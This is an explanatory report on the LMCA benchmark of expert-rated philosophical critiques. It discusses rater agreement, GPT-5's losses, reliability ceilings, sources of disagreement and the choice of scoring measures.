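| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

All three people's ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, by 22 to 33 per cent. Only Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's.

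The comparison uses Cooper's first ratings, including some that she later revised, so Cooper and colleagues regard the human losses as a conservative measure of how well a judge could do. They concluded that LMCA could still separate models from experts, but that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance.

But the other raters had an advantage over GPT-5. They worked with Cooper on the small team that wrote the rubric and discussed many critiques together. Some of their agreement may come from habits they picked up from each other, such as how much detail they expect from a critic. An outside philosopher with only the written rubric would be a fairer comparison for a model, and might well have agreed with Cooper less often than her colleagues did.

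### The rating test set

The team also randomly chose 52 critiques of 19 positions for more people to rate. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52. Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23, so 23 critiques have six raters, 20 have five and 9 have four.

The raters first rated the critiques separately. They then spent 7 to 8 hours discussing them in two meetings, or roughly 8 to 9 minutes per critique, and continued the discussion in writing. They could revise their ratings but were told to do so because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed.

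Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the average of everyone's final ratings, again using the custom weighted loss. The ranges below run from the closest rater to the furthest:

| | The critiques everyone rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.153 | 0.169 |

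On the full set, the rater furthest from the average moved to within 0.069 of it. For the vast majority of large disagreements, any two people's final ratings differed by at most 0.3, and only three remained large.

GPT-5 rated the critiques without hearing anyone's objections, so it is fairer to compare it with people's first ratings than with their final ones, which make it look far worse than the people. In the first ratings on the full set, the person furthest from the average was at 0.127 and GPT-5 was at 0.169. On the critiques everyone rated, the furthest person was at 0.149, almost as far from the average as GPT-5, but that figure is very uncertain because the margins of error on this smaller set run as high as 0.073.

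The draft also reports how well the first ratings ordered critiques of the same position, measured by weighted pairwise ranking error (lower is better). People scored between 0.007 and 0.024, and GPT-5 scored 0.068. GPT-5's margin of error was 0.07, larger than its score, so we can conclude very little from this result.

The final ratings are weaker evidence of agreement than the first ones because the raters were no longer independent. If two people who haven't spoken both give a critique 0.3, something about the critique probably led them both there. If one starts at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, and they settle on 0.5 after talking for ten minutes, they may only have split the difference. One of them might also have given way because the other spoke more confidently or had rated the rest of the dataset.

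Discussion can also make ratings better, for example when a rater learns that they misread a sentence and corrects their rating. The instructions discouraged raters from giving way for no reason, and the three large disagreements that remained suggest that they didn't feel obliged to agree. Still, the losses alone don't show how much of the convergence came from better understanding. If a second group discussed the same critiques separately and reached similar final averages, that would be much stronger evidence that discussion improved the raters' understanding.

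The way the team measured agreement also makes the human losses look smaller, because each person's ratings are included in the average they are compared with. With four raters, a person's distance from this average is three quarters of their distance from the average of the others, and with six raters it's five sixths. Correcting for this would raise the final human losses from between 0.058 and 0.069 to roughly 0.07 to 0.09. GPT-5's ratings weren't part of the average, so its loss wasn't reduced in this way.

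Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, suspects that a similar overlap explains why one common check overstates how reliable ratings are. On a large set of speech recordings, the check gave a reliability of 0.72, but the average ratings from two separate halves of the raters correlated at only 0.30. Overlap also makes agreement on LMCA's test set look better than it is, but the effect should be much smaller.

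Cooper's results are the most relevant to the rest of LMCA, since most critiques have only her rating. Her first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, near the high end of the raters' range. After she double-checked them, but before she saw anyone else's ratings or discussed them, the distance fell by more than a third to 0.077, slightly less than any rater's initial distance. Part of this drop is explained by her ratings counting towards the final average, but it also suggests that many of her first ratings contained slips that a second reading could fix.

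Two things may explain why Cooper began so far from the average. She had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric. She also didn't know which critiques were in the test set, while the other raters usually did and may have taken extra care. Her first ratings are therefore probably typical of her work elsewhere in the dataset, and the other raters' may be better than usual.

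### What a raw loss leaves out

A loss measures how far apart two raters are, but whether that distance is large depends on how much the critiques vary in quality. Suppose two experts typically differ by 0.1. If the critiques range from hopeless to excellent, the experts will agree about nearly all the important differences. But if every critique deserves a rating between 0.25 and 0.35, they can't reliably tell the better ones from the worse ones.

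Some of LMCA's ratings also barely vary. All the ratings Cooper and colleagues print in full give 0 for dead weight and 1 for single issue. If the rest of the dataset is similar, a rater could match the others on both dimensions without reading the critique. Both dimensions count towards the custom weighted loss, so this easy agreement lowers it.

Reliability measures deal with this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the spread of the items they rate. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, treats each rating as the sum of a true score and a random error:

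X = T + ε

T is the rating a critique would get on average from many raters of the same kind, and ε is one rater's error. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of ε)

Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean. If the true scores have a variance of 0.09 and the errors have a variance of 0.03, the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.03) = 0.75. If the critiques were more alike and their true scores had a variance of only 0.01, the same errors would give a reliability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25. The typical gap between two raters would be the same in both cases, and so would a raw loss.

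Nobody can observe the true scores, so researchers estimate reliability from repeated ratings of the same critiques. The intraclass correlation does this by comparing how much ratings vary between critiques with how much they vary between raters of the same critique. One version gives the reliability of a single rater's ratings, and another that of the average of several raters' ratings. In the example, averaging two raters' ratings halves the error variance to 0.015, which raises the reliability from 0.75 to 0.09 / 0.105, or about 0.86.

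Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same problem through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same critique. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever critiques they belong to. With the numbers above, alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.24 = 0.75, the same as the intraclass correlation. Alpha also allows for different numbers of raters per item, which would suit LMCA.

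The LMCA draft gives neither measure, nor any correlation between raters, so we can't directly compare its raters with the three experts in Wachsmuth and colleagues' study. The team has the ratings it would need to calculate alpha.

Even high reliability wouldn't rule out mistakes that all the raters share. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that is reliable but wrong because it always reads two degrees too high.

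### The best score a perfect judge could get

If the human ratings contain errors, even a perfect judge can't match them exactly. The draft estimated the best possible loss by treating the final average ratings on the test set as the truth. A judge that gave those ratings would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against her double-checked ones. GPT-5's loss against her first ratings was 0.206, so by this estimate about 60 per cent of it came from noise that no judge could avoid.

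The difference between 0.126 and 0.079 shows that the ceiling depends on how much work the raters put in. Cooper and colleagues planned to double-check more ratings, have a second person rate more critiques and add harder arguments, so that the ceiling would stay above the best models' scores.

By August 2026 the team was reporting LMCA results on a scale where 100 means a model exactly reproduces the human ratings. According to Epoch AI, the score is 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. The correlation is 1 if the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in line with the experts', even if the model is always stricter by the same amount. Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible ratings to score roughly 85.

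Classical test theory connects such a ceiling to reliability. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, gives the derivation for school essays, and it works the same way for critiques. A perfect judge gives each critique its true score, T, while the human rating is Y = T + ε. The correlation between them is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance of T and Y is just the variance of T. Therefore:

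correlation = variance of T / (SD of T × SD of Y) = SD of T / SD of Y = √reliability

A ceiling of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. Roughly 72 per cent of the variation in the human ratings would reflect the true scores, and the rest would be noise. Uto tested the formula on simulated essays with known true scores, and its estimates came within about 0.01 of the best agreement a perfect grader could reach.

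It isn't clear how the LMCA team calculated 0.85. The announcement of the Conceptual Reasoning Index attributes it to agreement between expert raters, and Epoch AI traces it to the roughly 50 critiques that four to six people rated, but neither gives the calculation. The team may have used the square-root formula, or it may have repeated the draft's method of correlating individual raters' scores with the final average. The draft's method could make the ceiling look too high, because the average includes each rater's own scores and the raters had discussed their scores.

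A third possibility is that 0.85 is the correlation between two experts, in which case the ceiling would be too low. A perfect judge's ratings contain no noise, so they correlate with either expert's ratings more strongly than the two experts' ratings correlate with each other. If the experts' errors are equally large, the correlation between them equals the reliability of one expert, and a perfect judge would reach √0.85, or about 0.92.

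According to Uto, research on essay grading often mistakes the agreement between two human graders for the limit on how well a model can do. On one collection of essays by English learners, agreement between two human graders averaged 0.50 on a standard measure. Uto estimated the real limit at 0.82, and one trained model had already reached 0.69.

If single ratings have a reliability of 0.72, ratings from a second expert who made errors of the same size would correlate with them at only 0.72. A model that scored 75 against single ratings would therefore agree with the rater better than a second expert would, despite being 10 points below the ceiling.

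The estimate is also uncertain because the test set is small. If 0.85 is a simple correlation over 52 critiques, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.75 to 0.91. The true interval is probably wider, since critiques of the same position aren't fully independent. The test set was a random sample of LMCA as it was in 2025, and the dataset has grown by about half since then. If the newer critiques are harder to rate, the ceiling may have fallen.

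The number of ratings per critique varies too, and this affects the ceiling. Cumlin proposes a formula for such cases:

ceiling = √((V − N) / V)

V is the variance of the average ratings across items. To get N, you divide the variance of each item's ratings by the number of ratings that item has, then average the results. On a set of film ratings where the number of raters per film varied widely, the usual intraclass correlation gave a reliability of 0.90. Ratings from two separate halves of the raters correlated at only 0.73, and Cumlin's method predicted 0.72.

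Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each, which LMCA's test set just meets. The formula doesn't work for a critique with a single rating, because one rating has no variance. So the noise for more than half of LMCA has to be inferred from the test set.

All of these methods count the raters' shared mistakes as part of the true score. Uto warns that if raters are biased in the same direction, the real ceiling may be lower than the formula suggests. Suppose 62 per cent of the variation in LMCA's ratings comes from how good the critiques really are, 10 per cent from mistakes that all the raters make, and 28 per cent from individual noise. A judge that reproduced the shared mistakes could reach √0.72, or about 0.85, while one that rated every critique correctly would reach only √0.62, or about 0.79.

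## What raters disagree about

When two of LMCA's raters gave the same critique very different ratings, they had often understood the texts differently. Cooper and colleagues describe differences in interpretation as perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that were hard to resolve, and differences in intuition or in verdicts as a much smaller one. This ranking is rough because they didn't count the causes of disagreement.

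On the rating test set, raters also commonly disagreed about how much detail a critic must give to refute a position, and sometimes about whether a line of argument was basically right. Large gaps in correctness ratings often arose because raters had estimated the share of true claims without counting and got it wrong. For example, a rater who gives 0.5 to a critique with ten equally important claims, two of them false, will normally change it to 0.8 once a colleague counts the false ones.

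### What the texts mean

One position is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about your own place in the world, such as what day it is or which of several identical copies you are. Anthropics is the study of how to reason about them. Pragmatists in this debate hold, roughly, that a question matters only if the answer could affect what someone does. The post also discusses updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

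Raters disagreed about what Oesterheld's post concludes. On one reading, it concludes that anthropics is still important even if you are sympathetic to pragmatism and updateless decision theory. On a broader reading, it also concludes that pragmatism is compelling and that anthropics is much less important if you are sympathetic to updateless decision theory.

The centrality of an attack on the pragmatist principle depends on how raters read the post's conclusion. On the narrow reading, the conclusion is about what follows for people who already like pragmatism, so the attack hardly matters. On the broad reading, the principle is one of the main claims, so centrality should be much higher. The group debated what the post concludes even though Oesterheld was one of the raters.

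Critiques can be ambiguous too, especially when a language model wrote them. Some are vague but point towards an objection the rater knows is good. In others, the model seems to make the right point by accident, and the sentences that follow show no grasp of it. Imagine a critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument that reads: "Premise 2 brings in morality. After all, Aunt Dahlia could be wrong about the weather." The first sentence hints at the objection that three raters considered decisive, but the second is unrelated to it. One rater might give credit for the hint, while another might decide the critic never had that objection in mind. The rubric doesn't settle this, because extra mistakes lower strength only if they change the meaning of what came before, and the raters would disagree about whether the second sentence does that.

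Cooper and colleagues give the critique of approval voting as an example of this, but the ratings they report for it don't fit. All four raters gave it at least 0.96 for correctness, and their overall ratings differ by only 0.08. They probably had another critique in mind.

The proposed remedy is to use more positions that only a fairly long argument can refute. Raters can easily read a simple, obvious point into a vague sentence, but they would find it much harder to mistake machine-written filler for a sophisticated argument.

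### Forced residential mixing

Raters also disagreed about which points were "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position already knows them. In one position, the author argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, first through public-housing quotas and, if those fail, by relocating households with fair compensation. The author argues that where people live controls their access to schools, transport and credit, and that discrimination has long confined many minority families to poor districts. The author expects mixed districts to make tax revenue and public services more equal and to slow the growth of wealth gaps.

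The critic replies that people are entitled to decide for themselves where they live and who their neighbours are, and that planners shouldn't override this right even for the sake of equality. All four raters gave the reply a centrality of 1, but they disagreed widely about its strength:

| Rater | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Kastner | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Emery Cooper | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
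| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

Oesterheld rated the critic's claims higher than Kastner did for correctness, but much lower for strength. So the gap in their strength ratings doesn't seem to come from Oesterheld doubting that people have this right. Cooper and colleagues trace the disagreement to how far the point had already been taken into account.

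Both ratings are reasonable. Anyone who proposes that the state move households, and offers to compensate them, must know that this overrides people's choices. The critic adds little except the claim that autonomy should take priority. But the author lists only benefits and never mentions the freedom to choose where to live, so a reader who found the proposal compelling may not have weighed it. Raters using the rubric must judge whether the author would already know the point, but an author can know about a drawback and still give it far too little weight. The rubric doesn't specify how to rate a critique that draws attention to such a drawback.

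### How much the reader already knows

A similar problem arises when a critique relies on a theory with well-known difficulties. One position is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act can be bad only if it's bad for some particular person. Deafening a baby harms that baby. But if the parents had selected a different embryo, the deaf child would never have existed, so it's hard to say that the selection harmed the child.

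Many people find person-affecting views intuitive, so the critique seems fairly strong at first. But philosophers have raised serious objections to these views. For example, they may imply that a policy that leaves people a century from now much worse off harms nobody if it also changes which people are born. Someone who holds these views may also accept a series of deals that is certain to leave them worse off. A rater who takes these objections into account will give the critique a lower score. The raters generally tried to strike a balance between the critique's initial appeal and these objections, but they didn't always agree on where it should fall.

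Cooper and colleagues think these cases support their claim that arguments are easier to evaluate in context. If the housing proposal had discussed freedom of choice, raters would have known what its author had already considered. This is plausible, but so far they have only found disagreement where context was missing. They could test the claim by adding a paragraph of background to such positions and having new raters rate the same critiques.

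### Strength in the middle of the scale

When two raters' strength ratings differed by less than 0.3 and both were between about 0.2 and 0.8, the raters sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference when they discussed it. Smaller gaps near the ends of the scale were easier to explain. If one rater gave 0.01 and another 0.1, they could usually point to a consideration or an interpretation that explained the difference.

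This makes sense, because the ends of the scale have clear meanings. A strength of 0 means that the critique does nothing to weaken its target, so one good point is enough to rule it out. Nothing comparable separates 0.45 from 0.6, so it means little if a model gives 0.6 where the rater gave 0.45.

### Freedom and the lack of money

One of the largest disagreements between raters depended on an intuition about freedom. The position is that lack of money, like lack of ability, doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. The author argues that freedom is social, meaning that whether you are free depends on how you came to be in your situation, and that only active interference by others can make you unfree.

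The critic compares a person born without legs to a person whose legs were removed right after birth by a government that picks people for this arbitrarily. Both live with the same constraint for almost their whole lives, and neither could have prevented it. The second person might not even know they ever had legs. But according to the position, the first person is free to walk around and merely lacks the means, while the second is unfree. The critic finds this counterintuitive and concludes that freedom depends on a person's situation, not on how it came about.

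| Rater | Strength | Correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Alexander Kastner | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Emery Cooper | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Here the raters split on correctness as well as strength. The critic's main claims are about what is intuitive, so a rater who doesn't share the intuition will doubt the claims and also find the argument weak. Such a rater might well feel that the government has taken away the second person's freedom while the first person has only been unlucky, in which case the example illustrates the position instead of refuting it.

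The dissenter was Cooper, the primary rater. If only Cooper had rated this critique, its rating in LMCA would be 0.35, and a model that gave it 0.70 would appear seriously wrong. The model's answer is close to 0.63, the average of all four ratings. More than half of LMCA's critiques have only one rating, nearly always Cooper's, and nobody knows how many of them the team would disagree about this much.

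### What discussion settled

In the rating test set, discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to a gap of 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. Two were about the freedom and housing critiques. In the third, the raters interpreted the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.

Raters who narrow the gap between their scores to 0.3 can still disagree. On the overall scale, 0.5 means a critique is a significant problem for the position, and 0.2 means it's closer to no problem at all.

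In the most encouraging case, raters who disagreed about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength. We would expect this if people can judge an argument separately from the verdict, but it's a single critique, and Cooper and colleagues don't identify it or give its ratings. They conclude that rating arguments instead of verdicts can reduce subjectivity substantially but can't eliminate it.

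The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first half requires a comparison with how much the raters disagreed about the verdicts, which they never measured. They could ask each rater for the probability that each position is true, then check whether raters who reject a position rate critiques of it higher. If so, the ratings partly reflect the verdicts that LMCA is meant to avoid.

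### Agreement among colleagues

The main objection to relying on the raters' agreement is that they are colleagues with similar training. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues listed Redwood Research as the affiliation of all four main raters, who supplied 1,390 of the 1,458 ratings in the draft. They may agree because they have the same taste in arguments, and someone with a different philosophical education might rate many critiques differently.

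*Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, Artstein and Poesio's survey of how computational linguists measure agreement, treats consistent ratings as evidence that raters understand the guidelines similarly, which is only a first step towards showing that the ratings are right. In *Unjournal data update*, Reinstein (2025) raises the same problem for expert reviews of research papers, where two reviewers' scores may be correlated because the reviewers share prejudices or misread the paper in the same way.

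Cooper and colleagues concede that with other raters, differing intuitions might have caused more of the disagreement. The freedom example shows how hard such disagreements are to resolve, and a more varied group might have had many more of them.

A pilot study in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* suggests that the choice of group can matter a great deal. It used the arguments that Wachsmuth and colleagues' three experts had rated, along with later ratings of the same arguments by students and crowd workers. For overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha was:

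| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 |
| Crowd workers | 0.14 |
| Experts and students together | 0.13 |
| Experts and crowd workers together | 0.18 |

Alpha is lower for the experts and students together than for either group alone. The two groups therefore seem to have applied different standards, and the students weren't just noisier than the experts. The crowd workers' average ratings, by contrast, followed the same general trend as the experts'. The researchers also calculated that a model exactly reproducing the experts' average ratings would miss the students' averages by 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 3.

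The group that agreed most had devised the rating scheme, just as LMCA's team devised its own. The group's members may have agreed more for that reason, or because they were better judges. The results probably overstate how much LMCA's raters disagree, because LMCA's rubric gives much more guidance about what each number means.

The objection also applies to some critiques more than others. Shared taste is a much more likely explanation when three people find the same thought experiment compelling than when a rater changes a rating because a colleague pointed out a sentence they had missed. Outside raters would therefore be most useful on critiques that rely on intuition, especially if the team chose people who disagree with its verdicts.

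### Keeping individual ratings

Perspectivists think researchers should stop treating all such disagreement as noise. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes perspectivism as the view that ground truth depends on individual perspectives. In its weak form, researchers consider several perspectives when they collect ratings. In its strong form, the model's output must also represent them.

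*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* applies this view to ratings of arguments. Its survey found 103 datasets, only 24 of which included each rater's individual ratings. The creators of three datasets had excluded raters for disagreeing with the others. The paper criticises this because it treats diversity as an error and makes the remaining group too uniform. It recommends recruiting raters with a range of perspectives from a defined population, recording relevant facts about them and having enough people rate each item.

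LMCA already meets part of this standard. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, it keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, with explanations. But Epoch AI's published score compares a model with the average of the experts' overall ratings, which hides any disagreement among the experts.

Suppose model A predicts that all four raters will give the freedom critique 0.63, while model B predicts that one will give it 0.35 and the other three 0.72. Both predictions average about 0.63, so a score based on averages can't separate them. A perspectivist could use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. For model A it's (0.28 + 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.15) / 4, or about 0.14. For model B it's (0 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.025, which is much better because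 model B predicted that one rater would differ from the other three.

LMCA has too few ratings to do this widely. At most 679 of its 1,461 critiques have more than one rater, and two ratings are weak evidence of how a larger group would divide. A cheap substitute is to simulate more raters. *A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) has a language model generate several evaluators suited to each argument and score it from each one's point of view. But these scores are only a model's predictions of how people would judge, and LMCA is meant to check models' judgements against those of real experts.

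Even with more data, the method might work worst for the people it's meant to include. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of perspectivist model on a large collection of datasets. The models were generally better at predicting people who tended to agree with others.

Deciding which disagreements to keep is harder. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that better materials or instructions could resolve from disagreement that depends on who the raters are, and adds that many cases contain both. The disagreement about the housing critique looks mostly resolvable, since one more sentence in the position might have made clear what its author had considered. The disagreement about the freedom critique seems to depend on who the raters are.

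Differences in interpretation are harder to classify. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. When people had to work out the argument behind a political tweet, some of their differences came from the difficulty of the task and others from real disagreement about which reading was soundest. If LMCA's texts are similar, clearer instructions will remove only some of the disagreement about what the texts mean.

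Raters can classify their own disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, annotators reviewed the cases where their answers differed. They marked some differences as errors and others as compatible answers that were all correct. Before this review, their answers were identical for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid.

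LMCA's raters could use the same labels, and the explanations they recorded would help. Without a step like this, a perspectivist score could reward a model for predicting raters' mistakes. Raters who approved the failed attack on Aunt Dahlia's first premise would have confused a report of a moral belief with a moral claim, but if a third of raters had approved it, a model would score best by predicting that a third would.

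## Turning ratings into a score for a model

Once a model has rated LMCA's critiques, researchers must choose how to compare its ratings with the experts'. Cooper and colleagues warn that the wrong choice could make the dataset much less useful. In their 2025 draft, they used two measures and said they weren't yet sure which was best. The LMCA score shown on the public leaderboard since August 2026 is a third measure.

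Suppose an expert gives three critiques of one position overall ratings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Model X gives them 0.7, 0.6 and 0.65, so it ranks the best critique first but puts the other two in the wrong order and rates all three fairly high. Model Y gives them 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, which is the right order, but it badly overrates the second. For comparison, someone who hasn't read the critiques gives each of them 0.467, the average of the expert's ratings.

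| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking error | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weighted pairwise ranking error | 0.033 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.317 | 0.183 | 0.289 |
| Mean squared error | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.79 | 0.66 | undefined |

Lower is better for every measure except the correlation. Model Y does best on both ranking errors and on absolute error. Model X has the higher correlation, and the person who read nothing has the lowest squared error.

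### Scoring the order of the critiques

The pairwise ranking error is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Take two critiques of the same position, i and j, to which the expert gave overall ratings hᵢ and hⱼ, with hᵢ higher. The model gave them mᵢ and mⱼ. The loss on this pair is:

- 0 if mᵢ > mⱼ
- 1 if mᵢ < mⱼ
- 1/2 if mᵢ = mⱼ

A pair doesn't count if the expert gave both arguments the same rating. The scorer averages the losses over the pairs for each position, then averages the results over positions. Model X gets one of three pairs wrong, so its error is 0.33.

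This is nearly the same as Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals 1 − 2 × the pairwise ranking error. Model X has a tau of (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

*ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tasks for language models, tests the same ability more directly. The model receives two arguments on the same topic and has to answer whether the first is better or worse than the second. It doesn't score the arguments, so how generously it scores can't affect the result. But each answer is marked either right or wrong, even when people gave the two arguments almost the same score.

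In the weighted pairwise ranking error, the loss for a pair the model gets wrong is the gap between the expert's ratings, hᵢ − hⱼ, instead of 1. Model X's only mistake is on the critiques that the expert rated 0.3 and 0.2, so its error is 0.1 / 3 = 0.033. Cooper and colleagues use this weighting because a mistake matters less, and is less certain to be a mistake, when the expert barely preferred one critique.

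The weighting makes a large difference when a position has many bad critiques. Suppose an expert gives one critique 0.9 and nine others 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. One judge puts the good critique first but reverses the order of the nine bad ones. Another orders the bad ones correctly but puts the good one last. Without the weighting, the first judge gets 36 of the 45 pairs wrong, for an error of 0.8, and the second gets 9 wrong, for an error of 0.2. With the weighting, the first judge's error is 0.027 and the second's is 0.17. The weighted result is the sensible one, because only the first judge found the critique worth reading.

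When a model rates two critiques equally, it should lose half the gap between the human ratings. The draft's formula mistakenly uses half the gap between the model's ratings, which is always zero in a tie. Under the formula as written, a model could get a perfect score by giving every critique 0.5. Cooper and colleagues clearly meant the human gap, because in their example the expert gives two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, and a model that rates them equally loses 0.01.

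The weighted error isn't a percentage like the unweighted error, so we need a baseline to interpret it. A judge that guesses at random gets half the pairs wrong, so its weighted error is about half the average gap. Random ratings scored 0.173 in the draft, which implies an average gap of about 0.35. A judge that got every pair wrong would also score about 0.35, so GPT-5's 0.080 is a little under a quarter of the worst possible score.

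Averaging by position gives some pairs much more influence than others. If a position has only two critiques, the penalty for a mistake on that pair is the whole gap for that position. Ten critiques form 45 pairs, so the penalty for a mistake on one pair with the same gap is a forty-fifth as large. Averaging this way prevents a few heavily criticised positions from dominating the score, but a noisy rating of one critique can matter a lot.

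Both ranking errors use only the overall rating, and only for positions with more than one critique. They also don't measure whether the model's numbers are right, so a model that rated three excellent critiques 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 could have a perfect score.

A ranking error is also awkward to use as a training target. Training methods usually require a loss that improves slightly when a rating improves slightly. If a model rates the worse of two critiques 0.7 and the better one 0.5, lowering the 0.7 to 0.69 doesn't change the loss, which jumps only when the two ratings meet. Cooper and colleagues mention the usual remedy of multiplying the loss by a term that depends on the gap between the model's own ratings.

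### Calibration and prior guesses

A more obvious measure is the mean squared error, the average of (m − h)² over all the critiques. In the example, Model X misses by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45, so its mean squared error is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.2025) / 3 = 0.111. The constant guess has a lower error, 0.096, although it contains no information about which critique is best.

A little algebra shows why. Let r be the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ratings, and SD the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of ratings is. Then:

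mean squared error = (mean of m − mean of h)² + (SD of m − r × SD of h)² + (1 − r²) × (SD of h)²

The first term is the error from ratings that are too high or too low on average. The second is the error from ratings that are spread too widely or too narrowly, given how informative they are. The third is the error that would remain after correcting both. For Model X, the three terms make up 30, 38 and 32 per cent of the squared error, so about two thirds of it comes from how the model uses the scale.

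We can correct this by stretching Model X's ratings. Its average rating is 0.65 and the expert's is 0.467. If we multiply each rating's distance from 0.65 by 6 and add the result to 0.467, the ratings become 0.77, 0.17 and 0.47. The mean squared error falls from 0.111 to 0.036, well below that of the constant guess, although the last two critiques are still in the wrong order. With three critiques it's too easy to find a correction that works, so a fair test would involve choosing the correction on one set of critiques and applying it to another.

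This kind of mismatch is a failure of calibration, which here means agreement between the model and the expert about what counts as, say, a 0.9. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with a model that rates only perfect and worthless critiques and can tell them apart 80 per cent of the time. If it answers 1 or 0, its mean squared error is 0.2. If it answers 0.83 or 0.17 instead, the error is 0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² = 0.161. It tells the critiques apart no better than before, but its error is lower because its answers are closer to 0.5. A model that was right only 55 per cent of the time would minimise its error by answering 0.55 or 0.45, which would give every critique nearly the same rating.

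This caution is useful when someone has to act on a rating, because a judge that is often wrong shouldn't sound certain. But Cooper and colleagues care mainly about whether a model can tell which critiques are better, and the squared error can hide that. When they wrote the draft, only a few of the strongest models had a lower squared error than you would get by giving every critique the dataset's average rating of a little over 0.3.

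A model's prior guess, the rating it would expect a critique to deserve before reading it, can also distort its score. Suppose two models understand nothing, and one gives every critique 0.3 while the other gives every critique 0.6. If the expert's ratings have an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, the first model's mean squared error is 0.09. The second's is 0.09 + 0.3² = 0.18, even though the models differ only in how good they expected the critiques to be.

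LMCA's average rating is low partly because of how the team collected and selected critiques, so knowing that average isn't much of a philosophical skill. Cooper and colleagues suggest that, for some purposes, researchers may need to recalibrate models so that their ratings have roughly the same distribution as the human ones. Recalibrating removes differences in generosity, but it hides a fault if someone plans to use the model's raw ratings.

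A model's score also depends on how many times it rates each critique. According to *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the usual procedure for LMCA is to have the model reason through a critique several times and average its ratings. Suppose a critique deserves 0.8 and a model gives it 0.9 on one run and 0.5 on the next. The average squared error of the two runs is 0.05, but the squared error of their average, 0.7, is only 0.01. Averaging also makes ties rarer. A fair comparison between two models should therefore use the same number of runs for each.

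### The custom weighted loss

The draft's second measure, the custom weighted loss, compares all seven ratings and includes positions with only one critique. It's an average of absolute differences, in which Δ stands for the gap between the model's rating and the human's:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

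The overall rating makes up half the loss. In the other half, the product of centrality and strength has a weight of 4, correctness and clarity have 2 each, and dead weight and single issue have 1 each. The weights add up to 10, so the product's share of the total loss is half of 4/10, or 0.2. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall rating, so a model that misjudges how far a critique refutes the position it targets will usually be penalized in both halves of the loss.

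If the human gave the critique a clarity below 0.5, the formula changes:

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.5 |Δ clarity|

Cooper and colleagues reason that if the rater couldn't tell what a critique meant, the rater's other judgements of it are unreliable. In that case, it matters most whether the model also rated the critique as unclear.

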